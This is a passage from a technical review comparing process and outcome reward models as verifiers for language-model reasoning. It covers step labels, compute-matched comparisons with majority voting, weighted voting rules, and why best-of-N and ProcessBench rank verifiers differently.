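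Annotators also looked for wrong steps in chosen solutions that had the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 4.4% of the ORM's choices and 3.5% of the PRM's, a difference of about two solutions out of the 200 checked per method.

Process feedback made a bigger difference when it was used to train the policy model. A policy model rewarded only for right final answers made reasoning errors in 19.8% of the solutions where it got the answer right, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions. Their final answers were wrong almost equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). So the evidence that process feedback reduces reasoning errors comes mainly from how the policy model was trained, and hardly at all from the choice of verifier.

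The two verifiers were also closely related. The team started with the trained ORM and trained it further on only 1,560 annotated solutions to produce the PRM, so the PRM had learned from both kinds of feedback. The ORM also behaved rather like a PRM. Its score after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. The team suspects that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers, as they do on olympiad problems.

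### Harder problems and more step labels

Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM beat the ORM on MATH at every number of candidates, and that its lead grew as the number rose. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting.

However, the two verifiers were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The PRM's was about a tenth of the size, shared no solutions with the ORM's, and consisted mostly of persuasive solutions with wrong answers. The team says the two models are not ideal for a direct comparison.

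They also tested both on recent exams that the base model could not have seen in training. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and the rest came from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each verifier chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% |
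| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the table rows add up to 234, and the overall percentages fit 234. The PRM's overall lead is about 21 questions, which is probably not luck, though its lead on the AMC is only three or four questions.

A second experiment removed the difference in training data. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy model and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

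- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first wrong step
- a single label per solution, also from the large PRM
- a single label per solution, from checking the final answer

The first two kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, but for a faulty one the step labels also show where the first error is. Knowing the location helped: when choosing among 500 solutions, the verifiers trained on step labels did best at every size of training set. The single labels from the large PRM also worked noticeably better than final-answer checks. The team attributes this to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which a final-answer check labels as correct. Part of the usual ORM's disadvantage therefore comes from incorrect labels, not from the lack of step-level detail.

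This experiment is the best evidence that step labels help in choosing answers to mathematics problems. Its main limitation is that the labels came from a PRM, so the experiment does not show how well cheaper step labels would work.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained verifiers with 9 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and general conversation. They gave the PRMs the cheaper Monte Carlo step labels for the mathematics only. When choosing among 64 solutions, the PRMs beat the ORMs on MATH-500 at both sizes. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the smaller PRM did better than its ORM and the larger one did worse. On the science questions of GPQA, the smaller PRM did worse and the larger one did better. Hou and colleagues conclude that the advantage doesn't carry over reliably to subjects without step labels.

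### A near tie in 2025

By 2025, the advantage of PRMs was hard to see even in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome model of the same size from an earlier release. For each problem, drawn from seven test sets, both models chose among the same eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The PRM averaged 69.3% accuracy and the outcome model 68.9%.

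The outcome model scored higher on four of the seven sets, including OlympiadBench (49.9% to 48.1%). The PRM's higher average comes mostly from Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems (46.0% to 42.6%), and from the science and mathematics questions in the MMLU benchmark (81.1% to 78.7%).

On ProcessBench, which tests error finding, the process model scores 78.3 and the outcome model 38.9. To get step scores from the outcome model, the team cut each solution off after every step and had the model score each piece as if it were complete. This puts the outcome model at a disadvantage, because it was trained to judge complete solutions and its scores for unfinished ones are likely to be unreliable. It still beat several public PRMs, though these were much smaller. The process model leads by 39 points in finding errors but only 0.4 points in choosing answers, and this mismatch has several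 causes. The two models were also trained on different data, so the near tie can't show what step labels alone contribute.

### Four verifiers in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison so far. They trained four verifiers from the same base model: a classifier ORM and PRM, and a generative ORM and PRM that write out a check before giving a verdict. The classifier PRM scores a solution by its lowest step score. The generative PRM stops at the first step it marks wrong and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, while the generative ORM gives only the overall verdict. Both generative verifiers average their scores over 10 or 16 separately written checks.

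In mathematics, the team trained all four verifiers on PRM800K. The ORMs' labels also came from the human step labels, since a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. Each verifier chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. The classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM, as in Lightman's experiments. Both generative verifiers beat both classifiers, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

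The other subjects came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 fields, including mathematics, law, history, chemistry and engineering. The training data were about 84,000 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 5,750 questions. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labeled the steps after being given the correct answer. The table shows how often each verifier chose a correct answer from 16 solutions, broken down by the policy model that wrote them.

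| Policy model | Classifier ORM | Classifier PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.1% | 60.3% | **65.3%** | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.0% | 68.0% | **70.1%** | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9% | 64.9% | **70.0%** | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 61.9% | 61.3% | **64.6%** | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.2% | 72.6% | **76.0%** | 73.8% |

The two classifiers always score within a point of each other. The generative ORM leads the next best verifier by two to five points in every comparison. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which slightly overstates its weakness, since it comes last for three policy models but beats both classifiers for the other two.

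The generative ORM also did best on GPQA. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative verifiers clearly beat the classifiers. When the team trained verifiers on one subject at a time, the classifiers got much worse and the generative verifiers only slightly worse, so the written checks seem to make better use of scarce data. They are slower, though. The generative ORM took 0.057 seconds per solution, about 100 times as long as the classifiers, which took 0.0005.

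The two experiments differ in both subject and the source of their step labels, so they don't establish that step labels help only in mathematics. Humans labeled the steps in the mathematics experiment, while a model labeled them in the MMLU-Pro experiment. The ORMs' labels on MMLU-Pro came from an answer key. The classifiers may therefore have tied because errors in the step labels offset the benefit of their extra detail.

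### Why long solutions might hurt a PRM

Lee and colleagues' first explanation for the PRMs' results is the length of the solutions. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps, as it does under a fixed threshold on ProcessBench. If a PRM wrongly flags each correct step 2% of the time, a solution with no errors passes with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 at 10 steps and 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36 at 50.

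False alarms matter less for choosing answers if all the candidates are equally long, because the risk is the same for each. When lengths differ, a short flawed solution can be more likely to pass than a long sound one. Suppose the PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and misses the error in a flawed 10-step solution half the time. That solution passes with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁹ = 0.42, while a sound 50-step solution passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36.

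Lee and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about PRMs that multiply their step scores. Let u_t be the true probability that step t is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let û_t be the PRM's estimate. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the solution's score is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\big).$$

The expected value of Δ² is at least the variance of this sum, which consists of the variance of each step's error plus twice the covariance of each pair. The theorem makes three assumptions:

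1. The errors have an average variance of at least σ² per step.
2. Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated.
3. No covariance is below −ρ.

At most kT pairs of steps are close enough to be correlated, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \;\ge\; T\sigma^2 - 2kT\rho \;=\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

If σ² is greater than 2kρ, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. Random variation in the text a generative PRM writes raises the bound further. For an ORM, which makes only one prediction, the corresponding theorem gives the error an upper bound that does not depend on T.

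The derivation is correct, but it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a fixed limit however long the solution is, which is most of its conclusion. An ORM may well be less accurate on long solutions too. The theorem also concerns the size of the error, while choosing an answer depends only on how the candidates are ranked.

The theorem also doesn't match the experiments, because it is about products, while the classifier PRM in the table uses its lowest step score. A longer solution still gives the minimum more chances to be too low, but the bound no longer applies. If accumulating errors were the main problem, using only the last step's score should help, because it doesn't combine scores. But it did slightly worse than the minimum for all five policy models.

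The measurements support the length explanation only in part. When the verifiers judged whether individual MMLU-Pro solutions had the right answer, both PRMs fell behind the ORMs as solutions got longer. For choosing answers, the team compared the average solution length in each subject with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the classifier PRM, 0.32 for the classifier ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's is. For the classifier PRM, there is no sign that length reduced the gain.

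Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs miss "aha" moments, in which a long solution corrects an earlier mistake. They tested verifiers on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer, and counted a verifier as right if it accepted them. The PRMs did badly, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones.

But many of these solutions never correct their mistakes, so a PRM should reject them. The larger PRMs may simply have found more of the errors. The result shows that PRMs and ORMs measure different things, but it provides little evidence about solutions that do correct their mistakes.

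### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The second explanation is label noise. To test it, the team flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. They then measured how well PRMs trained on these labels judged GSM8K solutions. The classifier PRM got sharply worse as the noise increased, but the generative PRM held up well.

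Random flips show that wrong step labels can ruin a classifier PRM, but not how many of the MMLU-Pro labels are wrong or whether those errors do the same damage. A model that labels steps probably makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and a PRM could learn to copy them. In a more direct test, a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabeled the MMLU-Pro steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The classifier PRM's accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the classifier ORM. With two or four solutions to choose from, its accuracy fell slightly. Better labels may help a little, but relabeling did not give the PRM the clear lead that PRMs have in mathematics.

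Noise can't easily explain the generative PRM's weakness, since that model tolerated noise in mathematics. Lee and colleagues point instead to how they made its training data. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote checks of the training solutions, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A check for the generative ORM has to match one label, while a check for the generative PRM has to match every step label up to the first error, so long solutions rarely pass. Overall, the filter kept 51% of the solutions for the ORM and 28% for the PRM. In engineering, where the shift in length was greatest, it kept 37% and 13.5%.

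The solutions used to train the generative PRM were therefore much shorter than those in the test. Its gains tended to be smaller in subjects where this shift in length was larger, with a correlation of −0.63. But those subjects may also have the longest solutions, so the correlation can't separate the effect of missing training data from the effect of length itself. Relaxing the filter reduced the shift by about a third but raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The generative ORM scored 70.0% on the same task, and none of the proposed causes has been shown to account for most of the gap between the two models.

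### Step scores from final answers alone

Two methods from 2026 produce step scores without any step labels. Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a solution is only as strong as its weakest step. Their model, LCA, gives each step a probability p_t that the solution contains an error by that point. Training combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

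It then pushes p̂ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right. The weights favour the steps that seem most likely to be wrong, and a smaller α favours them more strongly. If the four steps of the cosine solution get the (invented) probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90, then p̂ is 0.90 with α = 0.1 and 0.65 with α = 1. A plain average would give 0.49.

The weighted sum gives every step some influence on the result, which prevents the model from turning into an ORM. When the team used only the highest p_t instead, the model quickly became one. It made meaningful predictions at the last step and output a trivial value at every other step, because the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is right.

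Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, takes a different route. The starting point is an ordinary reward model, which learns to give the better of two responses a higher final score. Two extra terms in the training objective pull the score at each earlier point towards the final score and towards the score that comes next. Ideally, each score then becomes the expected final score given the text so far:

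$$r(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, s_1, \dots, s_T) \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t\,\big]$$

In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct.

On ProcessBench, LCA has an average F1 of 40.2 with a 7B base model and 37.6 with a 3B one. The 7B version beats a PRM that Jia and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions (27.8). Nikulkov's model scores 44.9 with an 8B base model, slightly higher than the best earlier method in the same comparison (43.2). The two papers use different base models and training data, so the 4.7-point difference doesn't show which method is better. Both methods score well below the classifier trained on PRM800K's human labels (56.5).

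Jia and colleagues also tested how well LCA chooses among 8, 32 or 64 solutions to MATH-500 problems, using three policy models. LCA averaged 55.2% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for the best rival PRM and 50.2% for majority voting. The comparison does not include an ordinary ORM, so it can't show whether the step scores made any difference to the choice. Nikulkov reports no such test in mathematics.

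These methods blur the line between the two categories because both models score every step, like a PRM, but learn from outcomes, like an ORM. It is more useful to distinguish them by what their scores are meant to estimate. LCA's score is meant to estimate whether an error has already occurred, which no later step can undo. Nikulkov's model is a value model, so its score estimates the eventual outcome and can recover after a drop, as it did in the Fibonacci example. This difference matters when a program has to judge an unfinished solution. For finished solutions, both scores should usually favour the same candidates, except where flawed reasoning has reached the right answer.

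The remaining gap to human step labels may come more from those exceptions than from the missing error locations. Jia and colleagues trained LCA on PRM800K with one label per solution, marking a solution correct only if human annotators had found no wrong step in it. With the best setting of α, LCA came close to a PRM trained on all the step labels. Accurate labels for whole solutions seem to be nearly enough to learn where errors are, although someone still has to read the steps to produce those labels.

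## Does reranking beat majority voting when the compute is equal?

Reranking can beat majority voting at equal compute, but usually by a small margin that depends on how much compute the verifier uses. Most papers give both methods the same N solutions, which leaves out the compute that reranking spends on scoring them. When voting can use that compute to generate extra solutions, reranking with a verifier that writes out its checks does worse than voting at small budgets and better only at large ones. A small classifier that weights the votes uses so little compute that it can help at small budgets too, though often by only a point or two.

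### What scoring costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure compute in units of one written solution. If a model writes S solutions and then V checks of each, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

Majority voting has V = 0, so it uses S units of compute. With 32 checks per solution, each twice as long as the solution, one checked solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. Four checked solutions therefore take as much compute as 260 unchecked ones, but a comparison at equal N compares them with a majority vote among only four.

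A classifier writes nothing, but it has to read each solution. Reading a token takes about as many operations per parameter as writing one, so the cost depends on the sizes of the two models:

$$C = S\left(1 + \frac{P_{\text{verifier}}}{P_{\text{policy}}}\right)$$

where P is the number of parameters. The table applies the two formulas to eight solutions.

| Policy model | Verifier | Cost, in unscored solutions |
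|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1.5B classifier | 8.4 |
| 72B | 7B classifier | 8.8 |
| 7B | 7B classifier | 16 |
| 7B | 72B classifier | 90 |
| 8B | 32 written checks by the same model (λ = 2) | 520 |

Classifiers are faster than these operation counts suggest, because models read text faster than they write it. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) timed a 1.5B classifier on AIME solutions written by a 32B reasoning model. Scoring 32 solutions on a single GPU took 2.0% as many operations as writing them, but only 0.1% as much time (1.66 seconds against 1,434). The 2.0% is lower than the ratio of the model sizes, partly because the classifier read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it.

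Extra votes can also add little time. The same GPU generated one solution in 273 seconds and four in parallel in 288, but eight took 448.

### Choosing among eight solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on the eight solutions per problem. Majority voting on these solutions averaged 66.2%, and coverage, the score a perfect verifier would reach, was 74.7%. Nine of the PRMs did worse than voting, with averages from 61.6% to 64.9%. Only the two that the team had trained on its filtered labels did better, with averages of 67.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 69.3% for the 72B version. The smaller model achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over voting, and the larger one about a third.

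When the language model QwQ-32B-Preview judged the solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, the winners averaged 67.6%, the same as the small classifier's picks. But each problem took seven written comparisons by a model more than four times the classifier's size.

The 7B PRM's lead disappeared under other conditions. With a 72B policy model, voting averaged 70.2%, the 7B PRM 69.9% and the 72B PRM 70.7%. With 64 solutions from the 7B policy model, on a partly different set of tests, voting averaged 56.3%, the 7B PRM 56.1% and the 72B PRM 59.2%.

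None of these comparisons counts the PRM's compute. Generating eight solutions and scoring them with the 7B PRM takes as much compute as generating 16 without scoring them, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a vote among 16. Their two experiments with the 7B policy model allow a rough comparison for the 72B PRM. Generating eight solutions and scoring them with this PRM takes about as much compute as generating 90 without scoring them, so a vote among 64 takes less. On OlympiadBench, that vote scored 51.1% and the PRM's choice among eight scored 48.1%. On English versions of Chinese university entrance questions, the two were nearly level, with 73.8% for the vote and 74.3% for the PRM's choice.

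On Minerva Math, by contrast, the PRM scored much higher than the vote among 64 solutions, 46.0% to 34.6%. However, voting among only eight solutions had scored 41.2%. Such a large drop with more votes suggests the sampling settings may have differed between the experiments, so none of the three comparisons is very reliable.

### More checks or more votes?

Singhi and colleagues compared methods at equal compute. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check its own solutions, using example checks written by GPT-4o. Each check ends in "Yes" or "No". They scored each solution by the average probability of "Yes" over its checks and kept the highest-scoring solution.

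On 128 MATH problems, this method with 32 checks per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution took 65 units of compute, so the method used about 16 times as much compute as the vote. Using fewer checks per solution improves the trade-off. When the team compared all the combinations by total compute, checking needed 8 times as much compute to match voting. Its best result was 3.8% above voting's best and took 128 times the compute.

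Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, but more checks past that point can still help pick out right answers that the vote misses, which is why checking eventually wins. The pattern was similar for other models and tests, although the exact multiples varied widely.

| Model that solves and checks | Test | Compute to draw level with voting | Best reported gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
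| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Some of these gains amount to very few problems. A gain of 2.5% is less than one problem on AIME 2025 and at most two of the 64 GPQA questions in the test.

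Hard problems benefited most. On the hardest level of MATH, 32 checks per solution raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. The near doubling of the score on AIME 2024 fits this pattern, but it probably reflects only a few more solved problems, because an 8B model of that generation solves few AIME problems.

The quality of the checks matters as well as their number. To reach the same accuracy, the fine-tuned 8B checker needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that the same model needed with only a prompt. Better checkers should therefore match majority voting with less compute, and the multiples in the table may be too high for current models.

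Once a budget is large enough for checking to pay, the remaining choice is how to divide it. For the fine-tuned Llama model on MATH, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best numbers of solutions and checks as

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}.$$

With ten times the budget, it is best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each. The number of solutions should grow faster because checking can't find a right answer that the policy model never wrote.

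The study is only indirect evidence about PRMs, because its verifier evaluates whole solutions. A generative PRM that writes a separate check of every step would usually have a larger λ, so it would need to be correspondingly more accurate to match majority voting at the same budget. The study also used the verifier's judgments alone, ignoring how many solutions agreed on an answer. Combining the two might have made verification competitive at a lower budget.

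### Weighting the votes

In the earlier class-average example, weighted voting picked the correct 84 (three solutions scoring 0.8 each) over 83.33 (four scoring 0.4 each). If the one solution ending in 82 is overrated at 0.95, best-of-8 returns 82 because it picks the highest-scoring solution, while weighted voting still returns 84.

Another rule, pessimistic voting, takes the average score of the solutions that give an answer and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

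$$\text{value}(a) = \bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here r̄_a is the average score, n_a is the number of solutions ending in answer a, and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5, the value Montgomery and colleagues use, 84 gets 0.54, 82 gets 0.43 and 83.33 gets 0.19, so the answer with a single high-scoring solution no longer wins.

The accuracy of reranking with their 1.5B classifier depended heavily on the rule for choosing an answer from its scores. On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions from the 32B reasoning model, majority voting scored 66.6%. Using the classifier's scores, best-of-32 reached only 60.8%, while weighted voting reached 68.8% and pessimistic voting 69.1%. Weighted voting also beat majority voting by 2.2 points on AIME 2024, 0.5 on LiveBench Math and 1.5 on GPQA.

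These gains hold at equal compute. Scoring all 32 solutions took 2.0% of the operations needed to write them, less than it would take to write one more solution for the vote. The classifier is an ORM, so the experiment can't show whether a PRM's step scores would work better or worse, but a classifier PRM of the same size reading the same text would need about as much compute.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared their classifier with Heimdall, a 32B verifier that writes long checks, using pessimistic voting for both. Checking 32 solutions once each with Heimdall took over 50% more operations than writing them, and nearly 76 times as many as the classifier needed. Even against Heimdall's best setting, two checks per solution, the classifier did better for compute budgets up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions, while Heimdall did better above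 that.

The paper's headline lead of 15.3% over written checks applies to a limit of 13.8 minutes on one GPU. According to the paper's timings, that is enough to write 16 solutions and score them all, or to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice. With only one solution, there is nothing to choose between. At 15.7 minutes, roughly enough for four solutions with two checks each, the lead was 2.8%.

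### What a low score should count for

Ordinary weighted voting has an odd feature. A solution that the PRM considers almost certainly wrong still adds a little to its answer's total, and enough such solutions can win. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive what each vote should weigh instead. They ask which answer makes the observed solutions and scores most probable. If the solutions are independent, the policy model is right with probability q, and its errors are spread evenly over the other m − 1 candidate answers, then a solution with PRM score p should have the weight

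$$w(p) = \log\frac{\Pr(p \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(p \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}.$$

The first term measures the information in the score, and the second measures how far the policy model can be trusted on this problem. If the scores carry no information, every vote has the same weight and the rule reduces to majority voting, provided the policy model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

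If q = 0.4 and there are three candidate answers, the second term is log(0.4 × 2 / 0.6) = 0.29. A score three times as common among right solutions as among wrong ones gives a weight of 1.10 + 0.29 = 1.39. A score twice as common among wrong solutions as among right ones gives −0.69 + 0.29 = −0.40. A vote with this negative weight counts against its own answer, and four such votes count four times as much against it.

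The assumption about errors is doubtful, since a tempting mistake can lead many solutions to the same wrong answer. The probabilities in the formula are also unknown in practice. Kuang and colleagues therefore tested a simpler weight, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(b/(1 − b)), which is negative when the score p is below b. They chose b separately for each pair of policy model and PRM, using problems with known answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH with 32 solutions per problem, averaged over five policy models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

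| PRM | Majority voting | Best-of-32 | Weighted by score | Weighted, with negative votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | **57.6%** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | **61.5%** |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | **62.6%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | **63.3%** |

Weighting votes by the raw score beat majority voting for every PRM in the table, and allowing negative votes helped further. Over all 35 pairs of models, the adjusted rule matched ordinary weighted voting with 37% of the compute on this test and 21% on MATH-500. However, b has to be chosen once for each pair, which took 1,000 problems with 32 scored solutions each, though far fewer problems were enough on MATH-500.

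These leads over majority voting were measured at equal N. With a 7B policy model, generating 32 solutions and scoring them with the 7B PRM takes as much compute as generating 64 for majority voting. With a 1.5B policy model, it takes as much as generating 181. The test problems also come from the MATH training set, which several of these PRMs were probably trained on. The best PRMs' gains of five or six points therefore probably overstate their advantage on new problems at equal compute.

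The benefit extends beyond mathematics. On MMLU-Pro questions from eleven subject areas, with 16 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 54.6%. Weighting the votes by scores from VersaPRM, a PRM for several subjects, raised the average to 57.7%, or 58.8% with negative votes.

### Reasoning models leave less to gain

Majority voting is harder to beat when the policy model is a reasoning model. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to choose among solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and found no gain over majority voting. For QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, both methods scored 76.7%. Estimated by parameter count, generating and scoring one solution took as much compute as generating 3.25 solutions without scoring them, so the PRM was the worse choice at equal compute.

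Letting a reasoning model rerank its own solutions did slightly better, with one AIME 2024 score rising from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem. On difficult problems, though, fewer than 10% of the solutions that the models accepted as correct were correct. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, also had models judge their own solutions. For two reasoning models, majority voting beat almost every more elaborate method. The study used no trained PRM, so its results are not direct evidence about PRMs.

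The most recent results come from *Hidden States as Early Signals*, in which Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) weighted the votes of 64 solutions per problem, once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and once with a tiny network of their own.

| Policy model | Votes weighted by | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nothing (majority) | 86.7% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| | PRM | 87.5% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
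| | Tiny network | **90.0%** | **71.7%** | **69.2%** |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Nothing (majority) | 83.3% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| | PRM | 83.3% | 71.7% | 66.4% |
| | Tiny network | **85.0%** | **75.8%** | **68.5%** |

The PRM raised the score in four of the six cases, lowered it in one and made no difference in one. Its gain from 86.7% to 87.5% is one more right answer in 120, because the team ran the 30 AIME problems four times. If the 7B PRM reads everything the 4B model wrote, generating and scoring 64 solutions takes as much compute as generating 176 solutions for a majority vote. The paper doesn't report a vote that large, but a gain this small gives little reason to spend the extra compute on the PRM.

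The tiny network did better in every case while adding less than a millionth to the operations. It reads the policy model's internal activations at the end of each step, which the policy model computes anyway while writing. Liang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 solutions by the same policy model, labelling every step right or wrong according to the final answer alone. Training on that model's solutions gives the network an advantage over a general-purpose PRM, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are inherently a better source than text. The network also needs access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models.

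### When voting cannot work

With enough solutions, majority voting returns whichever answer the policy model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among thousands of solutions is almost always wrong, and sampling more will not fix it. Weighted voting gets the problem right if the average score of solutions with the right answer is more than 4/3 that of solutions with the common wrong answer.

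Zhang and colleagues' results for AIME 2024 show how much room there can be to improve on majority voting. Among 64 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the right answer appeared for 15 of the 30 problems, but the vote chose it for only 5. The 72B PRM chose it for 7, and the outcome model of the same size for 11. Sampling more solutions for the vote would probably have helped little, because on most of the ten problems where the right answer appeared but the vote missed it, a wrong answer had already received more of the 64 votes.

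A verifier that finds correct minority answers can still do worse than voting if it also overturns correct majorities. On problems from the 2023 AMC, the same 72B PRM scored 72.5% with 64 solutions, while voting scored 77.5%. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, a verifier has to keep the majority answer when it is right and choose a different one when it is wrong. On easy problems the majority is usually right, so reranking has more chances to lose accuracy than to gain it.

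Majority voting cannot choose between attempts at some tasks. Every attempted proof of a theorem ends with the same conclusion, so counting conclusions does not separate valid proofs from faulty ones. Comparing the full text does not help either, because two valid proofs may share hardly a sentence. Liang and colleagues mention code generation and long-form writing as further tasks that would need something other than majority voting. Without a verifier, an attempt at such a task would be picked unchecked, so even a weak verifier may be worth the compute if it ranks sound attempts above faulty ones more often than chance would.

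## Why do best-of-N gains and error detection rank the same models differently?

Best-of-N rewards a verifier for choosing a right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong, while ProcessBench rewards it for finding the first wrong step. A change in training labels can therefore raise one score and lower the other. However, the best-of-N differences behind this reversal are small, and the two tests mostly rank PRMs of very different quality in the same order.

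### One base model, four sets of labels

Zhang and colleagues found the reversal when they trained the same 7B base model on four sets of step-labelled solutions. Two sets contained the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a language-model judge. The other two were the Math-Shepherd data and the human-labelled PRM800K. Each resulting PRM then chose among the same eight solutions per problem on seven test sets.

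| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | **65.9%** | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | **56.5** |

The Math-Shepherd data gave the worst result on both tests, but the other three datasets rank in reverse order from one test to the other. The cleanest comparison is between the judge's labels and the team's own Monte Carlo labels, because only the labels differ. Using the judge's labels instead raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points and lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6. PRM800K also differs in its solutions, which come from a version of GPT-4 and cover only MATH problems. The 860,000 solutions in the judge and Monte Carlo datasets come from Qwen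 models closely related to the policy model in the test.

The Monte Carlo PRM does worse than the human-labelled PRM only on hard problems. It scores 74.0 against 68.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, but 19.4 against 50.7 on the OlympiadBench part. This makes sense if the completer finishes school problems reliably but often fails on olympiad problems even when every step so far is correct.

The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo and human labels differ by only one point in best-of-8, and more than two-thirds of that gap comes from Minerva Math, where they score 41.9% and 37.1% respectively. Those percentages fit a set of 272 problems, which makes the difference 13 problems. The average gap on the other six test sets is about 0.4 points. In an earlier trial by the same team, the PRM trained on human labels scored between those trained on hard Monte Carlo labels (65.5%) and soft ones (64.4%),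 so the order can depend on how the labels are rounded. None of these PRMs matched majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

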